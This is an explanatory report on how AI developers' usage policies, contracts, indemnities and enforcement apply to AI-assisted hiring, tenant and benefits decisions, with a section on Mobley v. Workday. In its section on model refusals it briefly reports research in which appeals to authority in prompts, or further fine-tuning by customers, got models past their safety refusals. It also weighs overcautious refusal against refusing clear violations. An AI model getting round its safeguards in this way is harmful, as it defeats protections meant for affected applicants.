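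Google can suspend a customer's access if the customer or its end users breach the acceptable use policy and don't fix the problem within 24 hours, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a machine-generated summary of the terms dated 12 October 2026. Google's latest changes extended the restrictions to AI agents. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* place a more direct duty on the customer, who "will ensure" that its end users use a preview product only for evaluation and testing, although Google exempts several models on its enterprise platform.

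A software vendor can pass the rules on by linking to them. IPsoft's *Generative AI* terms, for example, bind its customers to the policies of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere by linking to each one. Because the terms link to the policies instead of copying them, they stay current when a developer revises its policy. But a human resources manager who wants to know if she can reject applicants by score has to open up to four documents and work out which model is behind the feature she uses.

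The vendor itself may not be subject to the newest rule. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer must follow the OpenAI policies that were in force when it last signed or renewed. A vendor that signed a one-year order in September 2026 could argue until September 2027 that only the older wording on "high-stakes decisions" applies to it, not the November wording on "high-stakes actions".

A vendor that wants recruiters to follow its rule would do better to write it into the contract as specific requirements than to link to it. For a tool that ranks applicants, the contract could require a trained recruiter to open each application before the employer acts on its score, and require the employer to tell applicants that AI took part. The employer could also report each month how many applications it received, how many it rejected, and how many of the rejected ones someone had opened. If it received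 1,000 applications and rejected 900 that no one had opened, the vendor knows that the employer isn't following the rule. An employer that hires through a staffing agency would need the same terms in its contract with the agency.

### Who pays when an applicant sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages when an outsider sues. Each of the three developers asks its customers for a broad indemnity and gives them a narrow one.

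OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, offer indemnity for claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, with six exclusions, but none for beta services. Google Cloud says its indemnity covers "third-party IP claims, including copyright", and Anthropic's is also limited to intellectual property. A developer might therefore defend a vendor accused of copying someone's job description, but it has not promised to defend a vendor against a discrimination claim, such as one alleging that its tool ranked women too low.

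ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, another machine-generated summary, confirms that OpenAI's January 2026 agreement kept the intellectual property indemnity and a cap on damages equal to 12 months' payments. Anthropic also caps damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months.

| Developer | What the vendor must cover | What the developer covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (customer's duty as of May 2025) | Claims related to the vendor's application, its inputs and outputs, or a breach of the agreement | Intellectual property claims |
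| Anthropic | Claims related to inputs or data from the vendor or its users, or to a breach of the usage policy | Intellectual property claims |
| Google Cloud | Claims arising from the customer's data or applications, or a breach of the acceptable use policy | Intellectual property claims |

Suppose the vendor pays the developer $60,000 a year, and a court orders the developer to pay rejected applicants $2 million because the employer used the scores without human review. The vendor may owe the developer the full $2 million, because OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt indemnities from their liability caps. If the applicants instead sue the vendor over a bias in the model that the vendor's tests missed, the vendor could try to recover its loss from the developer. But it bought the service largely "as is", and could normally recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI or Anthropic.

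Vendors must indemnify both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the terms differ in a way that could matter in a discrimination case. OpenAI's May 2025 text covers any claim related to the vendor's application, even if the vendor followed every rule. Anthropic's indemnity arguably covers nearly as much, since a résumé is an input and a claim about its score is "related to" that input. But it excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the indemnified party's own violation of law. If a court found that Anthropic had broken discrimination law, the vendor could refuse to pay for that part. OpenAI's customer indemnity has no matching exclusion.

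An indemnity is also worth no more than the vendor can pay. A vendor with $300,000 and no insurance would cover 15% of the $2 million, and the developer would have to pay the rest. The vendor will want the employer to indemnify it in turn, but a large employer can often refuse. A developer with many small vendors therefore keeps some of the risk that its contracts assign to them.

### What a rejected applicant can do with the contract

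An applicant can't normally enforce any of these terms. The May 2025 agreement rules out "any right or cause of action" for third parties, and OpenAI describes this as the specific intent of both sides. Anthropic's commercial terms do not expressly deny third parties such rights, but they are for the benefit of the parties and their permitted successors.

Courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract made for her benefit, and an applicant's lawyer could argue that she qualifies because Anthropic describes its high-risk requirements as "meant to protect individuals". The argument is probably weak, because wanting to protect someone isn't the same as intending to let her sue. The applicant may also not know which developer's contract to rely on, since Anthropic lets the employer disclose that it used AI without naming the model.

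She could still complain to the developer if she learned which one it was. Anthropic can suspend a vendor when it reasonably believes that the vendor or one of its users is breaking the policy. A suspension might help later applicants, but it wouldn't reopen her application. If the vendor contested the suspension, the dispute would go to private arbitration, so she might never learn whether an arbitrator found a breach.

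A drafter who wanted applicants to have an enforceable right could require the employer to make a promise directly to them. The application form might state that a person will re-examine any rejection on request within 14 days. The applicant could then hold the employer to that promise without finding two contracts between other companies.

### Access through a cloud or another intermediary

Many vendors rent their models from a cloud company that offers several developers' models through one account. Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers who reach Claude this way or through authorised resellers. The cloud company also has its own rules. Oxen.ai's *AI Policy*, which gives the terms behind each model the company offers, lists Google's terms, Google's Prohibited Use Policy and Anthropic's terms for several Claude models on Google's cloud.

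A vendor subject to both has to meet the stricter one. For example, a monthly review of the ranker's overall results might satisfy Google but not Anthropic.

The developer with the stricter rule may also see less of how its model is used. Under its March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) received usage data such as the volume of requests, but not their content. It could learn that a vendor had sent 1,000 requests on Monday, but not whether they contained résumés. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* documentation, in a 2025 copy, allows Google to log suspicious prompts for up to 30 days, though customers can ask to opt out. Google keeps these logs to check for breaches of its own policies, so it has no reason to act on a request that breaks only Anthropic's rule. Anthropic can still question the vendor, whose contract requires it to answer reasonable requests for information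 about its use.

Running a model through a cloud provider may also change the indemnity. The foundation models on Google Cloud's list of indemnified services are all Google's own, including Gemini and Imagen. A vendor that runs Claude there would have to check whether anyone indemnifies the vendor, even for copyright claims.

Some intermediaries provide raw access to a model and let customers decide how to use it. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for any "model-access intermediary platform" or other service that lets third parties reach its models directly. Without such a rule, a vendor whose account OpenAI had closed could regain access under another name through a reseller. Anthropic also forbids resale that it hasn't expressly approved.

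A company doesn't need OpenAI's approval "solely because" its product uses OpenAI's models to power its features. This exemption for ordinary applications covers the résumé ranker, since the employer can only submit résumés and read scores. If the vendor adds a box in which recruiters can type any request and sends the text to the model unchanged, that looks much more like direct access. The word "solely" suggests that the vendor can't rely on the exemption just because the box is part of a recruiting product. Through approval, OpenAI would learn who the intermediary is, but not how each of the intermediary's customers handles applicants. The products most likely to rank applicants are also exempt from approval.

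### Government buyers

Government agencies decide who receives public benefits, and they are often in a better position than private customers to negotiate changes to a developer's rules.

OpenAI gives government customers the same rights as everyone else by default. But the order form overrides OpenAI's policies where they conflict, so an agency with enough bargaining power could negotiate an order that removes the human-review requirement. Anthropic openly reserves the power to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. It doesn't exempt the requirements for benefits decisions from this power or commit to publishing the changes. A tailored contract could let an agency refuse claims without review, or add protections such as a deadline for deciding them.

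Agencies may also buy through resellers under separate terms. Carahsoft, a reseller to public bodies, hosts a Google Cloud agreement written for public-sector customers and a version of OpenAI's terms for government purchasing. A claimant who reads the usage policy on a developer's website can't be sure that it binds the agency. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by publishing each departure from the standard rule, even without naming the agency.

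The best-known refusal of a developer's restrictions came from the US military. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to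 rehear the case it had lost.

That dispute shows that a powerful buyer may punish a developer for insisting on a restriction. It is weak evidence of whether a welfare department would object to human review, which many caseworkers would presumably welcome. But benefits agencies have reason to share the government's concern about control, because Anthropic can suspend a customer over a suspected breach and accepts no liability for the consequences. An agency that processes 10,000 claims a month through Claude could reasonably ask what would happen to those claimants if Anthropic cut off its access. A developer could address this by agreeing to a transition period in which the agency keeps paying existing claimants but can't use the model to refuse anyone.

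In January 2026 the Pentagon told its purchasing officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. The instruction covers military purchases. If a benefits agency had the same wording in its contract, human review would remain mandatory only where a law or government rule already required it.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, access to critical government services. Agencies must test these systems, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum doesn't bind state agencies, such as the Michigan agency whose system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. In a state with no rule of its own, the developer's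 contract may be the only document that requires a person to review a refusal.

### Open-weight models

When a vendor downloads a model, the developer has no account to suspend, but some developers still attach conditions to the model's use. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct" in providing employment, credit, housing and other economic benefits. Users also agree not to let others use the model this way.

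The clause covers the same areas as the OpenAI and Anthropic rules, but it doesn't require human review. Its wording is arguably better than Anthropic's on disparate impact, because it isn't limited to conduct "on the basis of" a protected trait. "Harmful conduct" might also cover rejecting a tenant over a misread payslip, although a reading that broad would make almost any serious mistake a breach.

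Meta's terms are more explicit than OpenAI's or Anthropic's about passing restrictions on to later users. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) incorporates a use policy and requires anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, to include a copy of the licence. This requirement works best when the employer installs the software itself, because if the vendor runs Llama on its own servers, the employer receives only scores. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* calls for a copy of the licence even with a service built on Llama, but an employer that receives a copy hasn't necessarily agreed to it.

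Enforcement is doubtful. Meta confirms that it can't see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless the user shares them. Meta can terminate the licence for a breach, and the vendor must then delete its copy, but Meta has no practical way to check that it did. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers that a computer produces during training. If it doesn't, Meta would have to rely mainly on contract, and a vendor that got the weights from someone else could deny accepting one. Meta also loses no money when an employer discriminates, so it would struggle to prove damages. It has little financial reason to act, since the licence makes the vendor indemnify Meta against any claim related to the vendor's use of the model.

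Other open-weight models come with no limits on use. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are standard software licences that allow any use, provided that anyone who redistributes the material keeps the required notices. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence. Two of the models in the mortgage audit, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, have Apache licences, so a lender could use either to refuse applicants automatically without breaking the developer's terms. Discrimination and lending law would still apply. Llama-3.1-8B, which has a use policy, showed the widest gap in that audit, so having a policy does not indicate how a model treats applicants.

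### How easily a vendor can switch

The case against a ban, and to a lesser extent against a review requirement, depends on whether a vendor can replace the restricted model with a good enough alternative. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the report found that both startups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

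None of these companies mainly screens job applicants or tenants, and the reasons given for adopting the models don't include avoiding a usage policy. The report is therefore good evidence that capable substitutes exist, but weaker evidence that restrictions drive customers to them.

Switching the ranker to another model would require modest technical changes. The vendor's program already sends text and receives a score, so the vendor would have to redirect those requests, adjust its instructions and repeat the paired test, which took 3,000 requests in the earlier example. It would also need servers or a hosting company, and would lose the developer's intellectual property indemnity. A vendor with one product could probably switch in weeks. A company that has built a model into dozens of products would find it much harder, and the House chairs warn that removing the Chinese models later would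 take years.

The incentive to switch models depends on what the restriction costs. Telling applicants that AI took part adds a sentence to a form, so few vendors would change models to avoid it. Human review is much more expensive. At the $4,000 per vacancy in the earlier example, an employer with 50 vacancies a year would save $200,000 by skipping it, and a rival vendor could advertise that saving. The saving disappears wherever the law requires review regardless of the model, so a developer's review requirement is most likely to lose customers where applicants have the least legal protection.

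The House chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work. This would limit the alternatives for a contractor that handles federal benefits, but not for a private employer or landlord. The chairs also recommend building up American open models. If American developers release those under MIT or Apache terms, a vendor could avoid a usage policy without using a Chinese model.

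## Detecting and acting on violations

If a vendor stays with a restricted model, the developer has to find out whether the vendor and its customers follow the model's usage rules. This is harder for hiring than for malware. Almost any request for ransomware breaks the rules, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all permit a request to rank job applicants if a person is properly involved in the decision.

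### From a flagged request to a closed account

Enforcement usually starts with a classifier, a program that reads a request or an answer and estimates how likely it is to break a particular rule. The developer trains the classifier on labelled examples and sets a threshold above which it flags the text. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent requests. Anthropic (2026) revises its classifiers based on how people use its models. Klyman points out that developers have less data for building filters against less common prohibited uses, and ranking tenants is probably one of these.

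People then review what the classifier flags. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an account OpenAI gave of its process in 2024. According to that account, OpenAI's reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right content, and the company investigated unusual patterns in requests from customers' programs. Reviewers can also read a random sample of unflagged requests to estimate how much the classifier misses.

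Providers can also learn of violations from outside reports. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines the company's own detection with reports from users. Anthropic's usage policy gives an email address for anyone who believes that a model's output is inaccurate, biased or harmful. A rejected applicant could write to that address if she knew that Claude was involved.

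If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end its access. Google notifies users once it has confirmed a violation. Its enforcement page mentions restrictions only for repeated violations, but those restrictions can extend to the user's whole Google account. In 2024, OpenAI also described taking action against users who repeatedly broke the rules. All three companies accept appeals.

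These measures work better for a person typing prompts than for the résumé ranker. The ranker scores 1,000 résumés in one run, so an employer could reject 900 people without review before the developer sends its first warning. It is unclear whether that would count as one violation or 900. Throttling would have little effect, because at ten requests a minute the run would take 100 minutes, and the recruiter might not notice the delay.

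Suspending the vendor would stop the scoring for every employer that uses its product. If one of 200 employers skips the review, the other 199 would lose the ranker too. A developer could instead require the vendor to disconnect that employer, and suspend the vendor only if it refuses.

### What the developer can see

A developer can investigate only what it receives and keeps. Some customers have zero-retention arrangements, under which the developer doesn't store the content of their requests. Anthropic uses such settings, where eligible, when outside organisations evaluate its models. A classifier can in principle still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't read the request later. This matters for hiring because a complaint may come weeks after the model scored the applicant.

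When a model is hosted in the cloud, its developer writes the usage rules but the cloud company handles the requests. The cloud company may have requests that the developer can't read, but it has to deal with many developers' rules at once. Amazon's cloud, which Klyman uses as an example, offered models from seven developers. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the 127 prohibited uses in his survey. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies and similar platforms had used the available tools to enforce each developer's policy.

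Developers that sell mainly to businesses can know very little about how those businesses use their models. IBM and Writer told the Transparency Index that they lacked key information from deployers about how heavily their models were used and for what purposes.

Privacy-preserving analysis groups similar conversations and reports totals without showing anyone the individual texts. Wan and colleagues credit Anthropic with leading on this kind of disclosure, including an analysis of one million consumer conversations. Such an analysis could show that résumé scoring is becoming more common, which would help a developer decide where it needs a classifier. But totals don't identify the vendor that skips human review, and a sample of consumer conversations would not include the ranker, because its requests come from a business customer's program.

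### Why the log doesn't show the violation

Even if none of these limits applied and an investigator could read everything in the vendor's account, she might find only the standing instructions, 1,000 résumés and 1,000 scores. She couldn't tell from the log whether a recruiter opened the low-scoring résumés or whether the application form mentioned AI. Under Anthropic's policy, those two facts determine whether there has been a breach.

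Anthropic's exclusions make the log harder to interpret. The vendor might say the scores are internal analysis, or that the model only applied the employer's fixed rule. A researcher running a paired test for bias would also send hundreds of résumés and ask for scores, without deciding anything about a real applicant.

The traffic sometimes shows that no person reviewed a decision. For example, a vendor's instructions might state that applicants who score below 70 will be rejected automatically. Agents leave more evidence, because they may carry out decisions as well as recommend them. If the log shows a score at 2:14:05 and a rejection email from the same agent at 2:14:09, nobody reviewed the application in between. Developers should be able to detect more of these violations as vendors replace scoring tools with agents, although a vendor that wants to avoid detection can have its own program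 send the emails.

In most cases the investigator will have to ask the vendor for records, such as the wording of the notice to applicants, logs showing which résumés recruiters opened, and the results of any seeded-error tests. Anthropic's terms require the vendor to answer reasonable requests for information about its use, but the vendor has these records only if its contract requires employers to supply them. A vendor with no such records has not necessarily broken the rule, but the developer would have good reason to set a deadline for it to start collecting them.

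OpenAI required customers to register their applications until November 2022, when, according to the change log in its usage policies, it replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Registration would not have shown whether recruiters read the résumés, but it could have told OpenAI which products ranked applicants, and so which customers to ask. OpenAI now has to use a classifier to infer which products do this.

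### The arithmetic of rare violations

Conversations about covered decisions are hard to identify accurately because they are likely to be a small share of all traffic. Suppose that 1,000 of a developer's million conversations concern such decisions, and that its classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The classifier flags 950 conversations correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 9% of its 10,940 flags are right.

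| Conversations | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| About covered decisions | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| About anything else | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

The classifier in this example is quite accurate, but most of its flags are wrong because few of the conversations concern covered decisions. Catching 95% of those produces fewer flags than wrongly flagging 1% of all the others. If 10,000 of the million conversations concerned covered decisions, about 49% of the flags would be right. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would have almost the same effect.

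Even a correct flag shows only that a conversation involves a covered decision, which may be legitimate. If one in five of the correctly flagged decisions lacked human review, the 10,940 flags would include 190 violations, or fewer than 2%. Reading all the flagged conversations at five minutes each would take reviewers about 910 hours, and they would usually still not know which decisions broke the rule.

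Random sampling doesn't help much with the 50 covered conversations that the classifier missed. They are spread among 989,060 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 on average to find one.

A developer can do much better by judging accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose it runs the classifier on 100 requests from each business account and investigates any account with at least 50 flags. A translation company would have about one flag and the ranker about 95. The method works less well when the classifier makes the same mistake repeatedly. For example, a service that helps job-seekers improve their résumés also compares résumés with job descriptions, so the classifier might flag nearly every request. Account-level checks would therefore give the developer a manageable list of businesses that handle applications, which it could then ask about human review.

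### Whether the model itself should refuse

A refusal stops a prohibited use before it happens and doesn't require an investigator. Klyman cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes training the model to refuse certain requests that break OpenAI's policies. But the hiring audits described earlier showed that current models do rank people. Those audits measured bias, not refusals, so they don't show how often a model adds a warning or how it responds to a tenant application.

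The models' compliance with requests to rank candidates doesn't mean their training has failed. A model that refused every such request would block careful recruiters as well as careless ones, along with job-seekers who wanted their own résumés scored. Anthropic treats needless refusals as a fault. Its documentation for Claude 3, which Klyman quotes, describes tests for cases where the model wrongly treats a harmless prompt as a policy violation.

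A warning would probably go unread in the ranker, even though it seems like a good compromise. The vendor's program keeps only the score and the two-sentence explanation from the model's answer, so if the model adds that a qualified person should review the result, the recruiter never sees it. The developer would have to require the vendor to display the warning next to the score.

The model could also ask whether a person will review its output. The vendor would then state in its instructions that a recruiter reviews every score, and the model cannot check this. Klyman cites research in which appeals to authority in a prompt got models past their safety filters, and other research showing that customers can weaken a model's refusals by training it further. A false statement would at least leave written evidence that the vendor knew the rule, which could help the developer in a later dispute.

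Refusal makes the most sense when the request itself describes the violation. If a landlord tells an agent to reject every applicant below a certain score and not to involve staff, that instruction is enough to identify the violation. The agent could offer to prepare the recommendations and leave the rejections for a person to send.

### Evidence outside the traffic

Some violations are easier to find on a vendor's website than in the requests it sends to the model. A vendor that advertises overnight rejection of unqualified applicants, with no recruiter involved, is describing a use that OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules forbid. Advertising "AI-ranked shortlists" doesn't describe a forbidden use, because a recruiter may still read every application. If the advertisement also names the model, the model's developer knows its rules apply and can ask the vendor to explain.

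Anthropic bars customers from marketing, selling or seeking funding for tools that run deceptive campaigns, such as networks of fake accounts, so advertising such a tool is itself a violation. Its requirements for high-risk recommendations contain no similar ban, so an advertisement for a tool that rejects applicants without human review is only evidence of a breach. A developer could extend the ban to products sold as a way to avoid human review, and could enforce it without reading applicants' résumés.

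Some employers told the pollsters described earlier that they reject applicants automatically, so some would probably tell a developer that asked. The polls can't show how many employers were breaking a developer's rule, because they did not connect the answers to particular models.

Disclosure is the easiest duty to check from outside. A developer could open the application forms of 50 employers that use the ranker and check whether they mention AI. If a form doesn't, the developer would have a reason to ask the employer about it, but not proof of a breach, since the employer might tell applicants later by email.

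Applicants and employees know things that neither the developer nor the vendor can see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse-event reporting, a system for collecting reports of harm after a product is in use, and suggests that existing regulators could act on the problems it uncovers. The report covers advanced AI in general, but the idea suits hiring and benefits well, because a misread payslip can look like an accident until 40 similar reports about the same screening product suggest a fault. The system would still depend on applicants learning that AI was involved, and OpenAI's and Google's policies don't require anyone to tell them.

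### What developers publish about enforcement

Klyman found very little public information about how developers enforce their policies. He compares developers unfavourably with social media companies, which regularly publish enforcement reports. He suggests that some developers may treat a policy as public relations, since publishing one costs nothing unless the developer invests in enforcement.

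An earlier edition of the Transparency Index, from 2024, found that 10 of 14 developers disclosed some general details about enforcement. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether users received a reason. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. This is hard to reconcile with active policing of automated decisions, although Google can also act against misuse under its other terms.

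The 2025 edition scores 13 companies on five usage-policy indicators. Two cover whether a company discloses its enforcement methods and whether it publishes enforcement statistics. The other three cover permitted users, permitted uses and regional differences. All 13 companies met the indicators on users and uses, so their totals partly reflect how they did on enforcement.

| Indicators met | Companies | Result on the two enforcement indicators |
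|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Anthropic | Met both |
| 4 of 5 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer | Met at least one |
| 3 of 5 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | Met one at most |
| 2 of 5 | Meta | Met neither |

These scores measure disclosure rather than effectiveness, so a company could publish excellent statistics about a system that misses most violations. Disclosure has also declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's documentation for its o3 model described enforcement in much less detail than its 2024 account had.

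Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The figures below come from Anthropic (2025) for late 2024, Anthropic (2025) for early 2025, and *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article on a site for software developers, for late 2025.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
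| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

The low success rate doesn't show that Anthropic was right about the other 96% or 97%. Anthropic decides the appeals itself, and most banned users never file one. Some may have broken the rules, and others may have found it easier to switch to another model.

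The totals also don't show how many bans, if any, involved hiring, credit, housing or benefits, such as bans for rejecting applicants without human review. By late 2025 they included bans for using Claude from unsupported countries and for other breaches of Anthropic's terms. They would not count a vendor that added human review after a warning, although that would be a better result for applicants than a ban.

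Google's enforcement page gives five examples of what its systems look for: dangerous or illegal activity, attempts to get around security, violations of privacy, fraud, and child sexual abuse material. The list doesn't include automated decisions about employment or housing, even though Google's policy prohibits some of them. These are only examples, so Google may still look for such decisions.

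A more useful report would cover consequential decisions separately. It would state how many customers the developer had questioned about human review, how many had produced records, how many had changed their product, and how many had lost access. Developers could publish those four numbers without naming anyone, and readers could then judge whether a lack of reported violations was due to compliance or to a lack of checking.

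### Deterrence and the cost of watching

A usage restriction can work even if the developer rarely catches violators. Klyman argues that companies are likely to comply with usage policies because they want to avoid legal risk, and that most users have no interest in breaking them. A large employer's lawyers may insist on human review simply because the vendor's contract mentions it. Klyman doesn't measure this effect, and he notes that cautious lawyers may instead recommend a model with fewer restrictions. Still, a low number of bans is weak evidence that a policy has failed, because users may be complying with it.

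Deterrence is weaker when the penalty falls on someone other than the party that broke the rule. If an employer skips the review and the developer finds out, the vendor loses its account while the employer keeps the money it saved. The vendor may also be reluctant to question a customer that brings in a large share of its revenue. The threat of suspension therefore works best on vendors that can monitor their customers and afford to lose one.

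Closer monitoring would catch more violations, but it would reduce the privacy of the people the rule is meant to protect. Résumés contain addresses and work histories, and benefits claims may describe illnesses or family breakdown. Klyman warns that monitoring users closely could lead to privacy breaches if the developer protects the data badly. Much of this data belongs to applicants, who have no contract with the developer and did not choose its model. Keeping a million résumés for a year to find a few hundred missing reviews would be hard to justify.

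Strict enforcement can also affect people who test for discrimination. A paired test looks much like a résumé ranker, so a classifier that detects one will often flag the other. If a developer bans bias auditors by mistake, its model's faults become harder to find. Klyman reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against research, and that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. OpenAI's current policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", though it permits model evaluation and benchmarking in its section on training other models.

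Much of the loss of privacy from monitoring is avoidable. The ranker sends the same standing instructions with every request, and they contain no information about applicants. A classifier that reads only those instructions can detect that the product scores résumés, and the developer can then ask the vendor for review records with applicants' names removed. Some vendors would write vague instructions to avoid detection, and the developer would need to examine those accounts more closely. For the other accounts, it could check for human review without keeping any résumés.

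## Judging who is liable under discrimination and consumer law

A rejected applicant usually can't enforce a developer's usage policy, even if the developer knows a customer broke it. She needs a law that gives her a claim of her own, and most of the relevant US laws apply to people in particular roles, such as employers, creditors and consumer reporting agencies. The employer in the résumé-ranker example plainly has such a role. It is less clear that the vendor does, and much less clear that the developer, which is two steps from the decision, does.

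No US applicant appears to have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta for supplying a model that another company used to make a consequential decision. Anyone judging whether a developer could be liable therefore has to reason from cases about vendors, and most of those cases are at an early stage. When a court refuses to dismiss a case, it decides only that the plaintiff could win if her allegations were true.

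### The vendor as the employer's agent

Federal discrimination statutes, including Title VII, the main one covering employment, define an employer to include the employer's agents. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that, under a test from a 1984 appeals court decision, an agent can itself be liable when the employer has delegated to it functions "traditionally exercised by an employer".

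*Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in February 2023, is the leading attempt to apply that test to software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers he had applied to. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting platform and was rejected every time. He applied for one of them at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

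In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the job of rejecting or advancing candidates to Workday's software. She was concerned that employers could otherwise escape liability by handing the decision to a machine. But she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since it didn't find jobs for people. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination for lack of specific facts.

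She added that Workday would not be an agent if an employer used its software only to apply criteria the employer had chosen, just as the maker of a spreadsheet program is not an agent of an employer that uses it to sort applicants by age. That exception does not cover the ranker's vendor, because its product rates how well each résumé fits the job.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people join by opting in. The group covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them, if the employer received the result or Workday rejected them automatically. Workday had argued that its software recommends nobody. Judge Lin pointed to its website, which advertised AI-driven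 "job recommendations", and to a feature that rates an applicant's match as strong, good, fair or low. A "low" rating could count as denying a recommendation even if a person made the final choice.

Under that reasoning, human review doesn't by itself take the vendor outside the agency theory, because the software still took part in the decision. This holds even if a recruiter reads every résumé, which may satisfy a developer's policy.

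Workday has lost most of the later rulings. In March 2026 the court held that job applicants, not just existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought Workday's argument against this was weak because decades of cases and regulations had allowed such claims. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

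In its latest filings, on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Its main arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), include that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Workday also argues that applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

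The comparison between employers is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose a biased tool halves an older applicant's chance of an interview, from 2% to 1%. Over 100 applications, the applicant would expect 98 rejections without the tool and 99 with it, and couldn't tell the difference from experience. The missing ages are a more serious problem, because nobody can calculate selection rates by age without them. In 2025 Judge Lin suggested using graduation years as a substitute.

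The plaintiffs also can't see Workday's own tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it. A developer could run its paired tests through lawyers to get the same protection. But a company generally can't withhold test results as privileged and also rely on them to show that its product is fair, so it has to decide early whether to withhold them or use them.

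### California law and the second step

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) gives applicants a more direct claim against vendors. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), a case about a company that gave job applicants medical examinations on behalf of employers, the California Supreme Court held that a business agent with at least five employees can be directly liable under the Act. In June 2026 Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability had to depend on its customers' liability. Under *Raines*, she reasoned, an agent is liable for its "own engagement in FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf" (quoted in Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). An applicant may therefore be able to sue a vendor without first winning against the employer.

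The same ruling let plaintiffs who live outside California bring claims under the Act, because they alleged that Workday designed, ran and controlled its tools from its California headquarters. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) notes that the jobs were in other states and countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also have their headquarters in California. If the Act covers a developer's conduct at all, it could protect applicants almost anywhere.

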